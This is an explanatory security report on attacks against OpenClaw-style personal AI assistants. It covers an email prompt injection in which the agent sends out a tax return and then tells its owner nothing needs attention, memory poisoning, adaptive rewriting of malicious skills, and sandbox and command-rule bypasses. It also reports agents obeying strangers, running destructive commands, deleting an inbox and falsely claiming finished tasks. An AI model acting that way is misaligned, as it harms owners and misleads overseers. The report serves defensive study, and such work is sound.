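| Repeating the user's request after every tool result | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Marking tool results and telling the model to ignore instructions in them | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| A separate classifier that aborts the run if text looks hostile | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Allowing only the tools that the request needs | 17.4% | 81.7% |

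GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model, so the percentages are dated, and the ranking of the defenses is more informative. Reminders and labels, which leave the decision to the model, did little to stop attacks. The classifier stopped most attacks but also caused a large share of ordinary tasks to fail. Limiting the tools worked best and interfered little with ordinary tasks.

That limit works better for narrow requests than for broad ones. The model chooses the permitted tools from the user's request before the agent starts work. "What's on my calendar today?" needs one tool, but "deal with my inbox" may need nearly all of them. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which can run commands, the same limit reduced the attack success rate only from nine in ten to five in ten.

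### One email, from the inbox to the attacker

Suppose an assistant runs on its owner's laptop with default tool permissions and can access the owner's mailbox, files and Slack. The owner has told it to check for new mail every half hour and handle routine messages. At 3 a.m. an email arrives that looks like it came from an accountant's office. A paragraph below the greeting is addressed to the assistant. It claims that the owner has agreed to share last year's tax return and gives an address to send it to.

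1. The gateway starts the scheduled run, and the model requests the new messages.
2. The email tool returns the note. The gateway adds it to the running text, below the owner's instruction to handle routine mail.
3. The model treats the paragraph as part of that job and requests the tax return. The file tool can read outside the assistant's workspace by default, so it returns the file.
4. The model requests a reply that includes the return. The gateway checks that the request has the right form and that the owner's settings permit the tool. Both checks pass, and the email goes out.
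5. The model reports that nothing needs the owner's attention.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of live OpenClaw agents, explains that the gateway silently drops the standard "nothing to report" reply after a scheduled check, so the owner never sees it. The sent folder and the transcript contain traces of the theft, but the owner has no reason to look there.

The gateway worked as designed. It can check who may start a run and which tools the model may use, but it can't check who originated a request. Pairing doesn't help, because it applies to people who message the assistant, and the email's text arrived as a tool result. Through Slack, the same email could also have made the assistant post the file in a channel or write to colleagues in the owner's name.

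Commercial products have had similar weaknesses. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. The security company PromptArmor used text hidden in one-pixel type on a web page to make Google's coding tool Antigravity collect credentials and send them out through its browser (Willison, *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*).

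### Removing one part at a time

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned Willison's warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check. The last property is broader than Willison's outgoing channel because it includes deleting files and changing settings, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft.

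An owner worried about the accountant's email could start by removing the assistant's access to private data. The assistant would get its own machine with an empty home folder and its own mailbox, to which the owner forwards selected messages. The attacker behind the hostile email would then have no tax return to steal. Meta writes that an injection has "no meaningful impact" in this configuration. That may hold for Meta's example, a test environment, but it doesn't hold for an assistant with a working email account. An attacker could still use the assistant to send phishing messages, run up the owner's bill with the model provider, or attack other machines from its shell. The owner would also lose most of what makes the assistant personal, because it could no longer find an old invoice, check a date against the calendar or log in to the phone company.

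Blocking untrusted content means letting the assistant read mail only from people the owner has approved. This stops the stranger's email, but not one from a friend whose account an attacker has taken over, or hostile text that a friend forwards in good faith. A filter that checks only the sender's name would also let through an email with a forged name. The restriction makes an assistant much less useful for managing an inbox, because it also blocks delivery notices and mail from new customers and the phone company. The owner also has to turn off web browsing, since almost any page could contain hostile text.

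An assistant that can't send messages can still draft replies for the owner to check. The model may open the tax return and put it in a draft, but the owner can see the unfamiliar address before anything is sent. This protection fails if the owner approves drafts without reading them, as Meta concedes. The attacker can also mislead the owner, for instance by making the assistant give the wrong bank account in its summary of an invoice. An assistant with a shell or an open browser can send data without the email tool, so the owner would have to block those routes too. The main drawback is delay, because replies and bookings wait until the owner wakes up.

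Giving up automatic sending is probably the easiest of these changes for most owners, because much of the work in an inbox is reading, sorting and drafting. Most of the vendors on Willison's list also fixed their products by closing the outgoing channel. But without automatic sending, the assistant can no longer act while its owner is asleep. Meta acknowledges that the rule will fit some popular uses badly, such as background processes, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. The same problem affects an assistant that runs all day, since it is largely a background process.

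### What lasting memory changes

The Rule of Two applies within a session, and Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context. But OpenClaw's sessions don't start empty. According to Shapira and colleagues, the gateway on every turn gives the model files containing the assistant's persona, its operating instructions and a profile of the owner, and the assistant can rewrite all of these files.

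Suppose the accountant's email asks for copies of all invoices to go to a second address for bookkeeping, instead of requesting the tax return. The assistant reads the email in a session with no access to private files and saves the preference to its long-term memory. A week later, the owner asks it to send an invoice to a customer. The assistant also follows the preference saved in its memory and sends a copy to the attacker. This second session appears to satisfy the rule because it seems to involve only the owner's words and files and an outgoing message.

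Deleting the original email or restarting the gateway wouldn't help, because the memory files stay on the disk. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes tests for this problem, in which testers plant text in one session, restart the gateway to clear the conversation, and then make a harmless request to see whether the text still has an effect.

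Anything the assistant saves after reading strangers' mail is itself untrusted, so the later session did have all three properties. Applied this way, the rule is very demanding. If all sessions share one memory and some of them read outside content, nearly every session counts as exposed and needs supervision. The owner could keep a separate memory for sessions that read outside content, or approve each change to the files, but either way the assistant would learn less from the mail it handles.

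*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) measured how readily assistants save hostile text and act on it. The researchers built a program that generates hostile emails, web pages, files and skills, along with the simulated applications around them. They assembled 330 test cases and ran them on seven agent systems with four leading models. The user's request was always harmless. Some cases tested whether the assistant would copy hostile text from outside into its memory, instructions or set of skills. The others began with the text already there and tested whether it led to a harmful action during a later task. The researchers judged whether an attack had succeeded by checking the result, such as a new line in a memory file or a missing document.

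Most combinations of system and model failed more than half the cases, and those that did better gave up a good deal of usefulness. Li and colleagues tried out the generated attacks on OpenClaw and selected cases partly for effectiveness, so an ordinary hostile email wouldn't necessarily succeed half the time. They also tested saving hostile notes and acting on them in separate cases, so the results don't show how often a complete attack would succeed. If an assistant saved 60% of hostile notes and later acted on 60% of those, the attacker would succeed 36% of the time. The more worrying result is that effective attacks cost less than ten US cents each to generate, and over 30% of the program's attempts produced one.

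### Reading mail all day

An assistant that checks for tasks every 30 minutes starts 48 runs a day, and each run that opens new mail gives an attacker another chance. If each hostile message independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if *p* is 1%, the probability that at least one of 100 messages succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

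| Chance per hostile message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

This is why Willison is unimpressed by products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "a failing grade" in web security. If a filter misses 5% of hostile messages and the model obeys every one that gets through, an owner who receives 100 hostile messages will almost certainly suffer a successful attack. A model that resists most of the messages that get through would considerably reduce that risk.

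Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose one assistant in a hundred always obeys a certain email and the other ninety-nine never do. The average success rate is 1%, and sending the same email 100 times to a randomly chosen assistant doesn't raise the chance of success. Real assistants probably fall between these extremes, since models vary from run to run but also have consistent weaknesses. An attacker who changes the text each time gets closer to the figures in the table, and one who learns from failures may exceed them.

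An assistant that runs all day also runs unattended. A person using a chatbot may notice an odd reply and stop, but nobody was watching when the assistant in the example finished its run at 3 a.m.

Early versions of OpenClaw were less active than the schedule suggests. Shapira and colleagues found in February that scheduled checks often failed to start and that people triggered most of what their agents did. An upgrade on 10 February fixed some of these faults, but the agents still didn't pursue goals without explicit instructions. An attacker who relied on the overnight check might therefore have had to wait for the owner to ask about new mail.

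### Attackers who keep rewriting

Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenClaw itself against an attacker that learns from failure, with the hostile text in skills rather than in a user's request. From 74 skills that security scanners had flagged on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry, they chose ten whose malicious action would show up in the agent's record. They first ran the skills unchanged. A program then rewrote each skill repeatedly, using the record of which tools the agent had called, with a limit of 20 OpenClaw runs per skill.

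| Model | Original skills that worked | Skills that worked after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A skill counted as successful if any version of it triggered the malicious action within the 20 runs, so the 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 is not the chance that a single attempt works. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 11% per attempt would be enough to reach 90%.

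The results for the original skills suggest that models have improved at spotting crude attacks. Nine of these ten skills, which people had written for real use, failed against all three models. In 2025, Willison wrote that there was "a very good chance" that a model would obey a plain order hidden in a web page. His estimate now looks too pessimistic for simple attacks on the models of early 2026, though ten skills is a small sample.

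Given the rewritten skills, an owner should take little comfort from this. OpenClaw's code is public and anyone can pay to use the models, so an attacker can test versions of an attack on a private copy and send only one that works. It is less clear how well the result applies to email, because an assistant is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill, which probably makes hostile text more effective there than in a stranger's message.

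All of these models are older than the newest ones on sale in October 2026. Newer models may resist better, so the spring percentages may not match current rates.

### Orders from people who can message the assistant

An approved sender, a member of a shared group chat or someone with a stolen gateway token can also give the assistant hostile orders directly. Two studies deal mostly with such direct orders, so their results shouldn't be quoted as rates for hidden prompt injection.

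Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, tested OpenClaw and five products built on it, mostly by giving the agents risky commands directly. Their 205 cases cover 13 categories, from looking around a system to stealing passwords and destroying files. A few cases hid the command in content, such as a comment in code that the agent had to review. They report more than 1,200 rounds, or about one attempt at each case on each of the six products.

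| System and model | Successful attacks, of 205 | Credential access, of 14 | Sending data out, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QClaw (Tencent), Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 (55.1%) | 12 (85.7%) | 12 |
| AutoClaw (Zhipu AI), GLM-4.6V | 102 (49.8%) | 8 | 2 |
| KimiClaw (Moonshot AI), Kimi K2.5 | 84 (41.0%) | 2 | 0 |
| ArkClaw (Volcano Engine) | 61 (29.8%) | 3 | 2 |
| OpenClaw, Kimi K2.5 | 50 (24.4%) | 4 | 3 |
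| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini | 40 (19.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| MaxClaw (MiniMax) | 33 (16.1%) | 1 | 0 |

The overall percentages depend heavily on what counts as an attack. Judging by the examples, the researchers recorded a success when the agent carried out the request, and many requests were ordinary administrative commands, such as listing the machine's network addresses. In one "execution" success, the agent printed four short test messages. In the two categories for exploring a system and its network, QClaw complied in 38 of 43 cases and OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini in 26. Excluding these two categories, QClaw complied in 75 of 162 cases (46%) and OpenClaw in 14 (9%).

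QClaw gave access to credentials, such as password files and the secrets in running programs, in 12 of 14 cases, while OpenClaw did so in none. With only 14 cases and probably one attempt at each, the exact percentage means little, but the difference is large. The model can't fully explain such differences, because OpenClaw and KimiClaw both ran on Kimi K2.5, yet KimiClaw complied in 84 cases and OpenClaw in 50. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the software around the model, including how freely it lets the agent chain tools together.

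Shapira and colleagues tested six OpenClaw agents in a less controlled setting. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own virtual machine and persistent memory. The agents had unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also use Discord, a chat service, and the researchers encouraged them to set up email accounts. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail, mostly through conversation but sometimes through outside files or the agents' memory.

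The study produced eleven case studies but no success rate, because a single clear failure was enough to document a weakness. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, carried out destructive commands and mistook an impostor for the owner. Other attempts failed. For example, one agent refused to help forge an email, and agents resisted some attempts at manipulation. The cases show that these failures can happen with realistic tools, but not how common they are or which model is safer.

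One agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it tried to protect a secret by disabling its entire email client, and it did not properly verify that the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the machine showed they had not. An owner who suspects a leak therefore can't rely on the assistant's answer and has to check the sent messages, files and logs directly.

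## Attacks and losses recorded so far

The best-documented loss to an OpenClaw owner is a theft reported in February 2026, in which ordinary malware copied the files that held an assistant's token, keys and memory. Researchers have also repeatedly found malicious skills on ClawHub, and some owners have described damage their assistants did with no attacker involved. Most of the other evidence shows people looking for gateways or trying to get into them, but not whether they succeeded.

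The strongest evidence is a trace that someone other than the victim can examine, such as a stolen file or malicious code. An owner's account is weaker, because they may misunderstand the cause. A security company's inference from web traffic or breach records is often weaker still. The browser takeovers and prompt-injection experiments show only that such attacks are possible, because researchers ran them on their own installations.

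### Stolen configuration files

The security company Hudson Rock found that an infostealer had copied one owner's OpenClaw files. An infostealer is malware that searches a computer for passwords and other valuable data and sends them to the attacker. Hudson Rock published screenshots of the stolen folder and several of its files, so the theft itself is well documented.

The malware took `openclaw.json`, which contained the gateway token and the owner's email address, and `device.json`, which contained the private key that the owner's device uses to identify itself. It also took the assistant's memory and `soul.md`, which describes how the assistant should behave. An attacker with the token and private key could probably pass both of the gateway's checks if the owner had already approved that device. The attacker would still have to reach the gateway, which Hudson Rock says would be possible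 remotely if the port was exposed.

Hudson Rock doesn't report that anyone used the stolen files. Its warning about a "total compromise of the user's digital identity" comes from its AI system's assessment of what an attacker could do with them. Hudson Rock says only that the memory files "likely contain" private messages and calendar events.

Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, a ready-made infostealer around since 2018. It searched for certain file types and folder names, and took the assistant's folder along with everything else. It had no module specifically for OpenClaw, but Hudson Rock expects malware developers to write them, as they have for Chrome and Telegram.

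The case therefore provides little evidence about the risks of exposed gateways. Malware on the owner's machine can read a token of any length, even if the gateway listens only on loopback. Hudson Rock doesn't explain how the infection began. OpenClaw made the theft worse mainly by keeping the token, the device key and the personal notes together in one folder.

Later articles can make this look like several cases. On 18 February, HUMAN Security (2026), a company that detects automated web traffic, wrote that researchers had documented infostealers taking OpenClaw secrets. It named no second victim and was probably referring to this case.

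### Malicious skills

Attackers have also used skills to deliver infostealers. Ying and colleagues cite a report by the security company Trend Micro on skills that spread Atomic macOS Stealer. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) cites a February bug report about yahoofinance, a ClawHub skill that spread a dropper, a program that installs further malware.

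The Hacker News describes another February campaign in which the skills contained no malware but directed people to imitation OpenClaw websites that did. OpenClaw's maintainers had just arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check the skills on ClawHub, and the attackers avoided detection by hosting the malware elsewhere. On 25 June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported further malicious skills, including two infostealers for macOS, in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*.

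It is much harder to say how common such skills are. The security company Securonix writes that ClawHub had 5,705 skills on 7 February, and that researchers estimated 12–20% of them to be "malicious or vulnerable". That would be about 680 to 1,140 skills, but it includes both skills written to harm their users and skills with mistakes that someone else might exploit. CyberDesserts gives a figure of 36%, from the security company Snyk, for skills with a prompt-injection risk, but that isn't a count of skills written to steal either.

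Download counts don't show how many people were harmed. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a test skill that reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. The researchers had exploited flaws in an API to make the skill look trustworthy, so the count may not represent 4,000 people. An installed skill may also fail. When Zhang and colleagues ran ten flagged skills unchanged, only one in ten worked on each model. But a skill that tricks the owner into installing a program from a fake website can work even if the model doesn't follow the skill's instructions.

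An anonymous Reddit user wrote that "real devs installed" something that was quietly taking cloud credentials, configuration secrets and SSH keys. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) quote the post in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* as an example of unsafe skills and plugins. The user seems to be describing other people's losses, so this is second-hand evidence.

### Damage without an attacker

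Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, said that her OpenClaw assistant had deleted her entire inbox. A Times of India article cited by Akhond and colleagues reported her account and the screenshots she had shared of her conversation with the assistant. A named person with screenshots is a fairly good source, but the screenshots show what the assistant wrote, and the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested sometimes falsely reported what they had done. The mailbox itself would be better evidence of how much was deleted. It is also unclear how much of the email she could recover.

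Two anonymous Reddit users quoted by Akhond and colleagues describe other incidents. One had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, and wrote that it "started to send messages in my Discord and Instagram" without permission. The post is hard to interpret because the user had connected Telegram but complained about Instagram. The user may have mixed up the names, or the assistant may have used a browser logged in to Instagram. An intruder could also have sent the messages.

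The second user wrote that the assistant got stuck in a retry loop overnight and used about two million tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, in six hours. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the loop would have cost $10, but an owner away for a month could have lost far more.

With the default settings, an assistant can run commands and write to other chat services without asking first, so none of these incidents requires a flaw in the software.

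### What the Reddit and GitHub reports can show

Akhond and colleagues collected more than 25,000 posts published between January and July 2026 in 13 Reddit communities. Two language models screened the posts, and people read the 1,218 that both had flagged and kept 162. From OpenClaw's GitHub page, the researchers took 358 issues (public bug reports and requests) with a security label and kept 180. They then matched each report to one or more entries in CWE, a standard list of software weaknesses, and found 521 weaknesses of 59 types.

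| Category | Weaknesses | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | Open gateways, permissions that are too broad |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Keys, chats or files visible to the wrong people |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text that steers the model, unchecked input |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | Unsafe skills, plugins and installations |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Poorly protected passwords and keys |
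| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Public interfaces, unsafe bind addresses |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Runaway loops and token use |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts or approvals |

The researchers didn't test whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses in this table, so a weakness listed here may be neither an incident nor a confirmed flaw. Many of the posts may only express concern. Of the seven posts that Akhond and colleagues quote as illustrations, only two, about the unrequested messages and the overnight loop, clearly describe something that happened to the poster. Another is a warning about what a malicious email "could" do. One that repeats the January news of "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways" accounts for five of the 521 weaknesses.

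Reddit posts also influence the percentages more than GitHub issues do, because each post was labelled with about two weaknesses on average and each issue with just over one. A post that lists several complaints about OpenClaw therefore counts several times. The 35.3% for access is a share of all these labels, so it doesn't measure how many owners had an access problem or how many attacks began with one.

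The rate of harm is unknown because nobody knows how many owners suffered a loss or how many owners there were in total. The 162 posts that raised a concrete security concern make up about 0.6% of the 25,000 posts, but that is a share of posts, not of owners harmed. One theft can lead to dozens of posts, or to none if the owner never notices it. People whose assistants work well have little reason to write about security, while companies often keep incidents private. The true rate of harm could therefore be higher or lower than any figure calculated from these reports.

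The screening may also have missed relevant posts. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none relevant, but at a 95% confidence level, up to about 1.5% of all the rejected posts could still be relevant. If the models rejected about 24,000 posts, they could have missed as many as 360, more than twice the number in the study. Akhond and colleagues therefore treat their counts as lower bounds and say the counts don't measure how common these problems are.

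### Probes and decoys

Sensors and decoys can record attacks that owners never notice. On 31 March, 9,993 addresses were probing port 18789, according to data CyberDesserts took from GreyNoise, which monitors scanning across the internet. GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them, about a third, as malicious, though it may have done so because of other activity. Some of the rest presumably belonged to companies that count exposed gateways. Other software uses the same port, so CyberDesserts doesn't treat the total as evidence that people were looking for OpenClaw.

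#### What visitors to a decoy gateway wanted

Decoys (honeypots) are better evidence of intent because they record what visitors ask for. In January, Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy gateway on port 18789, and the first probes arrived within minutes. Visitors checked that the gateway was working, listed its agents, conversations and connected devices, and requested its configuration and chat history. On a real gateway without authentication, the configuration request would have returned the stored credentials that O'Reilly had warned about. Some visitors also asked to use an old version of the gateway's protocol, apparently looking for an installation without the latest fixes.

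This is good evidence that by late January some people understood OpenClaw's interface and wanted the secrets behind it, but weaker evidence that there were many of them. Fogel and Cohen list only seven source addresses, one of which sent 67% of the traffic, and don't give the total number of requests.

Fogel and Cohen also overstate how much the attackers knew. They write that every method the attackers tried exists in OpenClaw's code, but their first finding describes attempts to run commands through a method that the gateway doesn't have. They suspect that these attempts came from a general scanning kit aimed at a flaw in another program, gemini-mcp-tool, and that someone had added OpenClaw's file paths to the kit. Other visitors tried generic requests such as "ping" and "echo". Fogel and Cohen further suggest that attackers were finding unpatched gateways, but a decoy records only what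 people do to it, so it can't show whether they found real ones.

#### Later sensors

*Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) describes a simpler search, recorded by a sensor in the SANS Internet Storm Center's network. Between 10 March and 13 April, the sensor received 52 requests for files such as `/.openclaw/secrets.json` and the stored credentials of other AI tools. Requests like these usually succeed only if someone has accidentally published their home folder on a web server. The requests apparently all came from one address, and the network's other sensors hadn't reported another source. Bruneau's list of requested files doesn't include `openclaw.json`, which held the stolen token in Hudson Rock's case, so whoever ran the search may not have known OpenClaw well.

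In June, a decoy login page for an OpenClaw dashboard attracted little beyond routine scanning. Its daily log, *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026), shows 25 events from seven addresses on 4 June, 24 of them generic probes. Nobody tried a username or password. On 15 June, the log shows six events, all generic. These low counts don't necessarily mean attackers had lost interest, because the decoy was behind ordinary domain names, and a scanner checking port 18789 on successive IP addresses might never have found it.

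#### What intruders do once inside

The OpenClaw decoys recorded attempts to get in, but little about what intruders do next. Larger studies of other AI services show more of this. The security company Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes campaigns against decoys for services such as LiteLLM, which passes requests on to many model providers, and Ollama, which runs models locally. The attackers' methods included running their own commands through exposed MCP servers and stealing credentials from memory.

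*Proof Over Prediction*, by the security company Zenity, reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on a worldwide network of decoys. Attackers began exploiting a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. Some also used other people's exposed AI services to run their own agents, which then attacked third parties without the service owners' knowledge. Zenity compares this to intruders using other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

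Neither company names OpenClaw in its main findings, so these results are indirect evidence. But an intruder can get much the same things from an unprotected gateway as from the services the companies studied, including stored keys and access to a model that someone else pays for.

### Exposed gateways in bot traffic

Two companies that sell bot detection looked for misuse in web traffic from machines with exposed gateways. DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* makes the stronger claim that attackers hijacked exposed gateways and combined them into a botnet, a network of machines under someone else's control. DataDome identified gateways by their fingerprint and looked for them in its customers' traffic. It found automated browsers copying prices and product listings from travel and retail sites. A smaller share of the traffic consisted of attempts to take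 over accounts or commit payment fraud.

This suggests that bots were running on machines that also had OpenClaw, but it doesn't show who was directing them. An owner can tell an assistant to collect prices all day, and a scraping business can rent a cheap server and install OpenClaw on it. DataDome notes that such servers appeal to "adversaries looking for disposable infrastructure", who would have no need to hijack anyone's gateway. Another program on the same server could also have sent the requests. Better evidence of hijacking would come from the servers, such as a record of a stranger logging in, or from an owner who didn't recognise the activity, but DataDome presents neither.

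HUMAN Security drew a narrower conclusion from similar traffic between 1 and 10 February. It attributes most of the traffic to browsers under OpenClaw's control, but acknowledges that an agent's activity is hard to separate from its user's. Some machines repeatedly opened articles on a news site through links marked as coming from social media, which made the visits look like real reader interest. One machine with an exposed gateway ran a tool that guesses the names of files and folders on WordPress sites. HUMAN Security calls this abuse but doesn't claim that strangers had taken over the gateways, so the victims may have been the websites rather than the gateways' owners.

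### The 549 instances linked to earlier breaches

In the first edition of its study, SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to "prior breach activity". SiliconANGLE took this to mean that some of the environments "had already been compromised", and Infosecurity Magazine interpreted it similarly.

SecurityScorecard explained the link in two ways, so a match could involve the server, its IP address or its hosting company.

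A search by address can link a gateway to an unrelated breach. For example, an owner might rent a server in January 2026 and install OpenClaw on it. If another customer had the same address in 2024 and lost passwords in a breach that year, the search would link the new gateway to that breach. A search by hosting company could link every gateway on that company's servers to a single breach.

To attribute a breach to the assistant, a researcher would have to show that the breach happened after the owner installed OpenClaw, and that the intruder got in through the gateway or something the assistant did. The 549 instances linked to breaches are 1.4% of the 40,214 that SecurityScorecard had found, but interpreting that share requires a comparison with similar servers that don't run OpenClaw. If 1.4% of those servers were also linked to breaches, the figure would not be evidence that OpenClaw makes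 a breach more likely.

The jump to 53,300 linked instances in the revised edition makes the figure even less reliable, because the reported count of exposed instances grew only about threefold. SecurityScorecard probably changed its matching rule or searched a much larger set of records.

Jeremy Turner, SecurityScorecard's head of threat intelligence, said in the company's *What Are the Real Security Risks of Agentic AI and OpenClaw?* that it was "only a matter of time" before attackers began actively exploiting the exposed gateways. He didn't present the matches as attacks, and he probably wouldn't have said this if his team had already found 549 successful attacks.

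## Repairs, audits and official restrictions

OpenClaw's developers, outside auditors and several governments responded to these problems during 2026, but each response addressed only part of the risk. Many of the repairs made it harder to reach the gateway or impersonate someone whose instructions the assistant follows. Running the assistant on a separate machine limits what an attacker gains if those repairs fail. China warned state bodies and banks against installing it on office devices. Except for removing the assistant, none of these measures stops the model from following malicious instructions in an email that its owner wants it to read.

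### What 470 advisories have in common

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* covers 470 security advisories (notices that describe a flaw) from 31 January to 15 April 2026 and sorts them by the part of the software at fault.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share | What a repair mainly limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway's connection interface | 121 | 25.7% | Who can reach and control the gateway |
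| Message channels | 119 | 25.3% | Who can direct the assistant |
| Rules for permitted commands | 77 | 16.4% | Damage |
| Tools for files, browsing and commands | 69 | 14.7% | Damage |
| Sandbox containers | 39 | 8.3% | Damage |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% | Who can direct the assistant |
| Text given to the model | 11 | 2.3% | Who can direct the assistant |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% | Varies |

This report, not the researchers, assigned the advisories to the risks in the last column, and some advisories fit more than one. By this rough grouping, about 39% concerned damage, 34% concerned who could direct the assistant, and 26% concerned access to the gateway. The gateway flaws included the most serious ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 high. But closing only the port would have left most of the other flaws in place.

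Few of the advisories involve prompt injection, partly because OpenClaw's security policy excludes most reports of it. The 2.3% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often such attacks succeed.

#### The recurring faults

Many of the channel flaws came from trusting names that users can change. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, each account has a permanent ID and a display name, and OpenClaw accepted a match with either. If an owner allowed "alice" to give the assistant orders, a stranger on the same service could change their display name to "alice" and direct the assistant. Telegram had a similar problem, because one person can give up a username and another can claim it.

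The researchers found this fault in 13 of the 35 channel advisories in their February data. OpenClaw's developers had treated it as a feature. One of their tests confirmed that the assistant accepted group messages by username, and the repair changed the test to confirm that it blocked them. Another ten advisories involved messages that OpenClaw accepted without checking that they came from the chat service. Each of OpenClaw's 15 channel programs had its own checks, so the developers could make the same mistake many times.

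The rules for permitted commands had a different weakness. OpenClaw judged a command by its text, but the operating system could interpret that text differently. For example, OpenClaw's rules for the `sort` program blocked the option `--compress-program`. Many Linux programs accept shortened option names, so `--compress-prog` passed the check and had the same effect as the blocked option. Approving BusyBox, a program that contains many small tools, could also approve any command run through its built-in shell.

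OpenClaw passed the sandbox's settings to Docker without checking them, including the list of host folders to share. Anyone who could change those settings could share Docker's control socket with the sandbox, use it to start a new container with access to the host's files, and so escape the sandbox. The repair added 691 lines of code and removed six, because most of the checks were new.

The researchers also combined three gateway flaws into one attack. One of the assistant's tools accepted any gateway address, so an attacker who could influence the model could make the tool connect to the attacker's server and send it the gateway token. The attacker could then use the token to log in to the real gateway and add programs to the list of approved commands. The assistant's next command could run those programs on the host. The researchers call the attack unauthenticated, but the attacker would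 still have to manipulate the model and reach the gateway, which is difficult if the gateway listens only on loopback. For the tool flaw, they cite what appears to be the advisory for CVE-2026-25253, the token leak through the control panel, so readers could confuse the two flaws.

The researchers think these faults kept recurring because each part of OpenClaw had its own rules for whom to trust. They recommend checking the whole path of a request in one place and labelling every piece of text in the model's input with its origin. OpenClaw already labels messages between an owner's agent sessions, which the model had previously received as ordinary user instructions. If all the text were labelled, the software could refuse a risky tool call whenever the input contained a stranger's text. But the labels wouldn't show which sentence had caused the call, so a strict rule would also block work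 the owner had asked for.

### Whether more advisories mean worse software

The daily rate of new advisories rose and then fell. The study counts 73 advisories in the 17 days to 16 February (about 4 a day), 150 in the next 12 days (12.5 a day) and 247 in the 46 days after that (about 5 a day). The first group came from a coordinated audit, so part of the early total reflects a deliberate search.

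Between 10 January and 30 April, OpenClaw received 1,309 reports. By the end of that period it had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, and it said the number coming in had dropped significantly. It had rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. With so many rejected, a raw count of reports is a poor measure of danger. The rejections don't undermine the study's total of 470 advisories, since those are probably among the published reports.

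However, OpenClaw is not a neutral judge of which reports are invalid. Its policy excludes some real dangers to owners, including open panels. One of its examples of a bad report, "if I already have the token I can do bad things", is fair if the report describes no way to get the token.

AI tools have also made it much easier to search for flaws. Engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber to look for bugs in open-source software, according to its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). In the first week they found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed fixes and 51 issues across 19 projects. AISLE, which calls itself the leading source of OpenClaw disclosures, uses an AI system that had already found 12 catalogued flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL. A popular project would probably have received many more reports in 2026 even if its code had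 been no worse than before.

People found so many flaws in a few months because they were looking more closely, but the flaws were already in the code. Similar faults that return after a repair are better evidence of a design problem. Snyk lists another display-name fault, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.5.7, although it affected only owners whose settings allowed matching by changeable names. The NixOS security tracker lists a flaw in versions before 2026.6.5 that let less trusted callers run actions beyond their approved permissions.

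### Claw Chain and the sandbox

In May, the security company Cyera described four flaws that an attacker could use after getting code to run inside OpenClaw's OpenShell sandbox. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) lists a malicious plugin and prompt injection as possible ways to do this.

| Flaw | Cyera's severity score | What it let an attacker do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | 9.6 | Write files outside the sandbox |
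| CVE-2026-44115 | 8.8 | Read API keys through a command that looked safe |
| CVE-2026-44118 | 7.8 | Claim the owner's rights |
| CVE-2026-44113 | 7.7 | Read files outside the sandbox |

The flaws in reading and writing files depended on timing. OpenClaw checked that a file was in a permitted folder and then opened it. Between the two steps, an attacker could replace the file with a link to one outside the sandbox, such as a file containing stored passwords.

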